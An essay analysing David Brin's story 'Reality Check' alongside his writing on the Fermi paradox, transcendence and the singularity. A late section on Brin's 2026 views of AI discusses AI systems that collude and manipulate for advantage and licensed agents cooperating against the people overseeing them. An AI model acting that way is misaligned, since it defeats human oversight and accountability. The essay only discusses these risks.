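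We can't tell how hard the past steps were from how long they took. Hanson imagines someone with one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, which would normally take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. In the rare successes, the last two locks take about 0.24 hours each, although one is ten times harder than the other, because anyone who took longer ran out of time. We likewise see only a history in which every past step was completed in time. The sages in Brin's story, who argue about whether the great trial lies behind them or ahead, couldn't settle the matter by timing their own evolution.

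The narrator's filter, becoming gods, comes between the eighth and ninth of Hanson's steps. People who fear a filter ahead of us usually think of war or ecological collapse, but Hanson's definition also covers Brin's version, because Hanson counts any civilisation that never expands as stopped, however pleasant its life. The narrator's evidence is thin because the gods have never met another species and are generalising from themselves.

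They would also have to be right about practically everyone. *Xenology*, an article Brin wrote for general readers in 1983, uses a figure of a million civilised races in the galaxy. If there are that many, and each decides independently, even a 50% chance that none expands requires each to stay at home with a probability of about 99.99993%. If each race contains a thousand factions that can act alone, each faction's chance of expanding must be a thousand times smaller still. A single race or faction that expanded would be enough to fill the galaxy. Brin cites a calculation by Eric Jones of Los Alamos that a species whose ships travel at a tenth of the speed of light could do so within sixty million years, a short time compared with the galaxy's age.

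Hanson argues that competition makes exceptions likely. If members of a population can hold different views and act on them, a few will try to settle any unused territory even if most are bored, and the settlers' descendants will come to outnumber everyone else's. He expects even "navel-gazing virtual reality addicts", who are much like Brin's gods, to want more matter and energy for better computers, and homes around several stars in case of a local disaster. To prevent this expansion, a civilisation would need something like a world government that controlled reproduction and even the spread of ideas.

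Part of this argument may not apply to Brin's gods. They want smaller lives, and Bostrom estimates that a single planet-sized computer could run human history many times over. They also become gods by 2174, probably before anyone could send out many starships, so there may be no earlier colonies to carry on without them. But the narrator is awake, and presumably so are some others. The narrator says they can send thoughts far across the cosmos, and in the longer text interstellar travel is difficult but possible. They also believe that other species exist. Someone who had used up every human melody would surely be interested in music made for different ears, so boredom gives the gods a reason to look for other species.

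In the same 1998 exchange as Broderick, Bostrom predicted that a superintelligence would spread colonies in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He expected it to keep its creators' values and to arrange matter to serve them. More matter would help serve most values. The wish to forget most of what one knows may be a rare exception, but it would explain the silent sky only if every superintelligence shared it.

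Vinge, replying to Brin in that exchange, wrote that self-destruction would explain the silence better than the singularity does. He didn't elaborate, but one reason is that bored immortals may produce a dissenter at any time over millions of years, whereas an extinct species can't. But self-destruction would leave most of the filter unexplained even if only one world in a million at our stage avoided it, which Hanson thought possible but unlikely.

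Brin himself has objected to his story's explanation. In *The Search For Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence*, an article he first prepared for a 2010 Royal Society debate, he argues that even if 99% of alien civilisations became addicted to virtual reality and stayed at home, the other 1% would soon dominate the galaxy. He made a similar argument in *Xenology*, long before he wrote the story. Selfish colonisers, he wrote, are likely to spread faster than careful ones, and a galaxy-wide agreement to leave Earth alone would require a cultural uniformity that is hard to achieve when no message travels faster than light. The story's narrator allows that some other race may escape the trap, but if one had done so early enough, we would probably have noticed.

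### Brin's catalogue of explanations

Brin has kept a long list of possible explanations for the absence of aliens since the early 1980s, and bored gods are one of them. *The Great Silence* (Brin, 1983) reviewed the explanations that scientists had offered. *The 'Great Silence'*, an outline by a lecturer who taught the paper, includes "transcendence", in which a species deliberately gives up technology as we know it for some other realm of adventure or understanding. *Xenology* has a category called "Seniors Only" for species that graduate to other interests, or that become immortal and too cautious to travel. Brin had therefore recorded most of the story's explanation 17 years before *Nature* printed the story.

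He sorts the entries with the Drake equation, which estimates the number of technological civilisations in the galaxy:

N = R × P × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

R is the rate at which suitable stars form, P the fraction of them with planets, and n_e the number of planets per system that could support life. The three f terms are the fractions of those planets that develop life, then intelligence, then technology, and L is how long a technological species lasts. Brin adds terms for how fast a species spreads, how long its colonies survive and how easily we could see them. Each explanation for the silence makes at least one term small. His gods are immortal, so L is huge, and the speed of expansion has to be almost zero to explain the silence.

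In Cato Unbound's *SETI, METI and the paradox of extraterrestrial life* (2014), Brin observes that people who think we are alone put the filter behind us and tend to be cheerful about the future. People who expect many aliens have to suppose that something stops them later. Brin ranks one such obstacle, feudalism, among his ten best explanations. Hereditary rulers took over most human societies that had farming and metal, and alien rulers might suppress science and forbid spaceflight for fear of losing power. This explanation deals with dissenters better than boredom does, because the rulers have a motive to stop them.

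Brin doesn't claim feudalism is the answer. In an interview with the magazine *Lightspeed*, he complained that eminent scientists tend to pick one explanation and call it obvious, in what he called "the only scientific topic without any subject matter". He had compiled about 70 explanations for the 1983 paper, and people had since proposed another 30 or 40, all flawed in some way. In his favourite, Earth, which orbits near the inner edge of the zone where water stays liquid, may have unusually large continents for a planet with life. Intelligent animals elsewhere might mostly be something like dolphins or squid, without hands, fire or any way to build a starship, and humans would be the ones who went visiting.

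## What Brin himself thinks of transcendence

Brin has argued against his narrator's explanation of the silent sky, but he could still agree that godhood would be dull. Before *Nature* printed the story, he was writing essays about transcendence, the idea that humans or their descendants could gain far more knowledge and power and live far longer. In those essays he expects our descendants to complain much as the narrator does, but he doesn't treat that as a reason to stay as we are.

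### The 1998 comment

In 1998 Brin commented on Vinge's idea of the singularity in an exchange that included Broderick and Bostrom. A book later reprinted the exchange as *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept* (2013).

Brin placed Vinge in a long tradition. For most of history, he wrote, people hoped to reach a higher state through prayer, moral behaviour or mental discipline. "Techno-transcendentalists" hope to reach it through knowledge and skill, often in a single field. Marxists and Freudians expected a correct theory of society or of the mind to make people happier, and eugenicists wanted to improve the human animal. Later enthusiasts promised nuclear power too cheap to meter, colonies in space, and perfect freedom through encryption.

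Brin warned that these hopes often come with contempt for ordinary society and a belief that salvation lies outside it. He suggested that this is partly because ordinary society is often unkind to bright philosophers and nerds. The gods in "Reality Check" have already transcended, but they feel the same contempt for their own peaceful world. They look for salvation in a simulation of the society that techno-transcendentalists want to leave.

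Brin still believed a singularity was highly likely, because the alternative was "simply too awful to accept". He argued that weapons of mass destruction were spreading to small groups and individuals, so people had to become saner and wiser quickly or perish. This is a reason to want a singularity, but it doesn't make one likely. His better evidence was that Western societies had never been so well educated or so sensible, and might continue to improve.

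Brin saw three options for humanity. It could achieve a singularity, or at least become a higher and more knowledgeable society. It could destroy itself, or it could retreat into a more traditional way of life that discourages risky exploration. He ruled out the grim high-tech future of *Blade Runner*, because a society with massive technology but no better accountability wouldn't last.

The mighty race in the story faces the same choice and bets on invention. In the comment, Brin recommends individualism, suspicion of authority and open flows of information, which let people hold one another to account. The mighty race does roughly this, teaching its children irreverence and building networks that spread every idea. Brin warned that too much suspicion could make a society fall apart, but the mighty race avoids this and gets everything it hoped for.

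So the narrator is complaining about a problem that success leads to. Brin had allowed for such problems in 1998, when he added that a higher society might have some "that we can't imagine".

The Jesuit thinker Pierre Teilhard de Chardin expected everyone to combine into a single, almost divine being. Brin had said he found this unappealing if the being absorbed all individuals and had only one thought at a time. He preferred a version from his novel *Earth*, in which people stay separate while contributing to a planetary mind. The gods in "Reality Check" are separate enough to miss one another, so their boredom can't come from the kind of merging Brin disliked.

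At the end of the comment, Brin compares our descendants to children, whom a good parent wants to see do better. He finds it poignant to imagine them living almost like gods, and hopes they will sometimes respect us and realise that we were "really pretty good for souped-up cavemen". Robin Chen feels much the same on her deathbed. Her heirs go well beyond respect. They call her generation lucky and blessed and pretend to belong to it, though they also call its members wastrels.

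### Heirs who complain

Brin's essay *Do We Really Want Immortality?*, which AOL's online magazine iPlanet ran a few months before the story appeared, comes closer to the narrator's complaint. Brin imagines asking an ancient Greek or Roman to list the powers of a god. Many of those powers are now routine, including flying, lighting a dark room with one finger, and watching events on the far side of the world. Few people feel divine for having them, because "nobody respects a gift if everybody has it".

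Brin then asks how much longer people could live. Most mammals, from mice to elephants, begin to decline after about half a billion heartbeats, and few reach a billion. An eighty-year-old human has had about three billion. He infers that evolution has probably already used the easy ways of slowing human ageing, so the restricted diets that lengthen the lives of mice will do little for us. If such diets greatly extended human life, he says, somebody would have noticed 200-year-old monks by now.

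This resembles the story's argument about melodies, with evolution in place of the early composers. But in the essay, Brin thinks harder methods may still be found, such as growing new organs or changing the genes that control ageing. The gods in the story have nothing left to find, however hard they try.

The essay also covers people who hope to become immortal by "downloading" themselves into simulated worlds, a hope Brin reports without endorsing. The gods in his story are already immortal and use simulated worlds because they want to feel mortal.

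Much of the essay is about what long lives would do to the young. If nobody died, there might be no room for new people, and Brin mentions John Varley's idea of limiting each person to one heir. He thinks older voters already have too much power over public money, and says that no civilisation can last if it ranks generous retirement benefits above good schools. The narrator of "Reality Check" never mentions a generation younger than the gods. Brin doesn't make the connection, but a shortage of children might explain some of the tedium in the Wasteland, since children find almost everything new.

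Brin does raise the possibility of boredom. He writes that people who could live for centuries might hide at home to avoid accidents, or "ennui" might drive them to dangerous sports. The story's gods do both, staying safely outside the simulation while part of them experiences danger inside it.

In the essay's closing lines, Brin predicts that the heirs of a better world will stop noticing its advantages and "fume over consequences we never foresaw". He calls this typical of adolescence and a clue that "our adventure has barely begun". This is strong evidence that the narrator doesn't speak for him. Brin would regard a god who fumes about the Wasteland as an adolescent heir, and he hopes we will face such problems because only success produces them. But Brin assumes that the adolescent has something to grow up into, which the narrator denies.

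### The wish to be secretly special

Brin returned to the subject in 2001 in *Seeking a New Fulcrum*, an essay for the television programme *Closer to Truth*. He asks why people still believe in telepathy and in moving objects by thought after two centuries of failed research. Physicists can measure everything that enters and leaves a region of space, and any change they can't account for points to an unknown influence. Researchers discovered X-rays and radioactivity this way, he says, and they would probably have found telepathy by now if it were strong enough to affect neurons.

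Brin thinks the belief survives because it expresses what people want. As a boy surrounded by volatile adults, he spent months trying to read their minds. He expects such wishes to come true eventually through technology, so that our great-grandchildren will send messages by thinking them, and later generations may forget that machinery in the walls makes this possible. The gods in "Reality Check" also have this power, but it doesn't make them happier.

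Brin's strongest objection to parapsychology is to its elitist belief that a few people have inherent powers that raise them above the common herd. He says much of the New Age flatters its followers in this way. He describes the fantasy that a special quality smoulders inside a person, "waiting for the right incantation to ignite it".

That also fairly describes the opening of "Reality Check", in which a secret message tells an ordinary reader that they may be a god. Brin then undercuts the flattery, because the incantation fails and the reader learns that godhood is so tedious that most gods would rather be ordinary. If Brin had the same objection in mind when he wrote the story, then the story is partly a joke about readers who would like to be the chosen one.

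In the 2001 essay, Brin also tells readers there is no guarantee that they aren't in a simulation, and says that telepathy might work in one if some inhabitants could reach the underlying code. He fears that the simulation hypothesis will become "the cliché of the next century". He claims only that nobody can disprove it, while the story's narrator makes the much stronger claim that the world "almost has to be" a simulation.

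### Good and bad singularities

By 2006, Brin had expanded his list of options. *New nanotechnology analysis* (2006), a notice from the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, includes his "Singularities and Nightmares" among essays on the technology's effects. *Singularity visions* (2009), a blog post introducing Brin as a guest writer, lists the essay's four possible outcomes for this century as self-destruction, a positive singularity, a negative singularity, and retreat. The post equates retreat with neo-Luddism, a rejection of modern technology.

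In 1998 Brin presented a singularity mainly as the way to escape disaster. In the new list he divides singularities into good and bad ones, and recognises that a singularity could itself be the disaster. "Reality Check" is hard to place on this list because its two generations would disagree about the outcome. Robin Chen would call it positive, but her immortal heirs would call it negative.

In *Brin#2 Thoughts on the Singularity*, Brin (2009) repeats the host's summary of his position, that we are probably heading for a singularity but it isn't inevitable. He had told the host that his singularity friends thought him "an awful grouch" and his conservative friends thought him "a godmaker freak".

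In the same post, Brin defends uplift, the idea behind his best-known novels, on the grounds that people hunger for company unlike themselves. Intelligent dolphins or chimpanzees would see the world differently, and could contribute to our art and philosophy and point out our false assumptions. "If there aren't aliens, then building our own sounds cool", he writes. This might also relieve the gods' boredom. With the powers that the narrator describes, they could presumably create many kinds of mind, each with its own ideas of what makes a good melody, though the narrator doesn't say whether they have tried.

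### "Stones of Significance"

Brin's other story about life after the singularity, "Stones of Significance", appeared in *Analog* in January 2000, two months before "Reality Check". Brin says on his website that he wrote it in response to a challenge to set a story after the singularity, "when humans have effectively become gods". This is difficult because a plot needs somebody who wants something and might fail to get it, and gods may want nothing that they can't have.

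In "Reality Check", Brin gets around the difficulty by making the lack of drama the gods' problem and sending them to our time to find some. "Stones" is much longer and stays closer to the gods. In a reader's note, *Stones of Significance by David Brin (1998)*, Wyle (2023) describes layers of beings, part human and part AI, who examine the metaphysics of their own existence. The year in the note's title is wrong. The gods in "Reality Check" don't seem to have such doubts, since their narrator speaks confidently of Reality Level Prime.

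Brin has printed the two stories, which approach the same challenge at different lengths, together in his collections. On his website, he says the creation of far superior minds will either leave humanity "in the dust" or force us to find a way to go along for the ride. "Reality Check" combines these outcomes. Robin Chen's generation dies, but its children become the gods, so humanity does go along and then gets bored.

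### His view of AI in 2026

Brin still hopes to go along for the ride. His 2026 book about AI, *AiLIEN MINDS*, closes with some fiction under the heading "We Get to Come Along!" The book came out in March, and he explains in a blog post, *AIlien Minds* (2026), that he updates it almost monthly because AI is changing too fast for ordinary publishing.

In an essay from January, Brin (2026) criticises both the "doomers" who expect AI to crush humanity and the developers who rely on clichés from history and bad science fiction. He doubts that we can make AI safe by teaching it ethics, because its training data contain many examples of people behaving badly. He would rather have AI systems compete and hold one another accountable, as rival lawyers, businesses and scientists do, and calls this "the only method that ever tamed human predators".

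The idea builds on his 1998 comment that science, justice, democracy and free markets all depend on mutual accountability. A lawyer has a reason to look for holes in the other side's case and the training to find them. Similarly, an AI that gained by exposing another AI's deception would have a reason to look for it, and might understand evidence that a human inspector would miss.

For this to work, people have to know which AI did what. Techstrong TV's *The 50-Year Mistake* (2026), an interview with Brin, summarises his complaint that current systems are "amorphous" and lack the separate identities that accountability requires. He wants every AI agent, meaning a system that can act on its own, to carry a unique digital licence. He also wants "white hat" AI to fight harmful AI on our behalf.

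The obvious difficulty with Brin's method is that rival AI systems may do better by colluding. Brin acknowledges this in his description of the book, which mentions AI systems that "collude and manipulate for advantage". A licence would help identify a culprit afterwards, but it wouldn't stop two licensed agents from cooperating against the people who issued the licences. Judges can also follow the arguments of human lawyers, but may not be able to follow those of far cleverer AI systems. Brin's method therefore looks most promising while no system is far ahead of its rivals or of the people who settle their disputes.

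He thinks stopping is unrealistic. In Metro Silicon Valley's *AI Risks, Jobs and the Future of Humanity*, an excerpt from the book, he recalls that scientists paused genetic engineering for about six months in 1975 while they agreed on safety procedures. That pause worked because the laboratories were few, known and willing to cooperate. He argues that some developers today expect trillions in profit, and that a forced pause would drive talent into secret laboratories.

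The excerpt also uses "ennui", the narrator's favourite word. Brin asks whether most people will face "a demoralizing plague of ennui" if AI creates abundance and does most of the work. They would be bored because nobody needs them, whereas the gods are bored because their ancestors made all the discoveries. Brin suggests a more modest remedy than a simulated life. He points to nail salons and gym coaches, trades that were once rare and now give many people a skill to be proud of, and wonders whether we, or a benevolent AI, should invent more such trades.

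### Warning, joke or praise of the present

Brin believes that frightening stories can be useful. In *DAVID BRIN's speculations about the future*, he suggests that Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* helped prevent the world it described by making millions of readers determined to resist it. He calls this a "self-preventing prophecy" and uses the phrase as a label for posts on his blog.

"Reality Check" would be a strange example, because it is unclear what its readers should do. The direct way to leave more discoveries for our descendants would be to make fewer ourselves, but Brin wants the opposite. On the page where he praises Orwell, he says that only a next generation both more ethical and vastly more powerful can save the world. The story is more plausibly a warning against disappearing into simulated worlds, and his concern about ennui in 2026 supports this reading. But the narrator gives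 the dreamer no good reason to leave, which is a serious omission if Brin meant to give that warning.

Brin's own descriptions of the story favour reading it as a joke. When he gave it away on his blog in 2016, he called it "more of a campfire story" than the others in his collection, which have more characters, dialogue and action, and he wished his readers "Pleasant dreams". His website introduces it with questions about déjà vu and how you would recognise a simulation, but doesn't mention the Great Filter or the boredom. These are advertisements, so they show how he likes to present the story more than what he meant by it. But "campfire story" fits, because campfire stories are supposed to give listeners a brief chill, and the narrator offers the reader one before saying goodbye.

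The best-supported reading of "Reality Check" is that Brin uses a joke to praise the present. The support comes from his other work. In 1998, he hoped our descendants would think well of us, and in the story they think so well of us that they want to be us. In a Gizmodo interview about superintelligence, he warned against fashionable pessimism, and a reader who feels unlucky to be alive around the year 2000 is an obvious target for the story.

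Brin and the narrator admire the period for different reasons. The narrator misses its danger and even its despair, which a god can enjoy because it has somewhere else to go. Brin admires the people trying to get rid of the danger, and in his essays he wants them to succeed.
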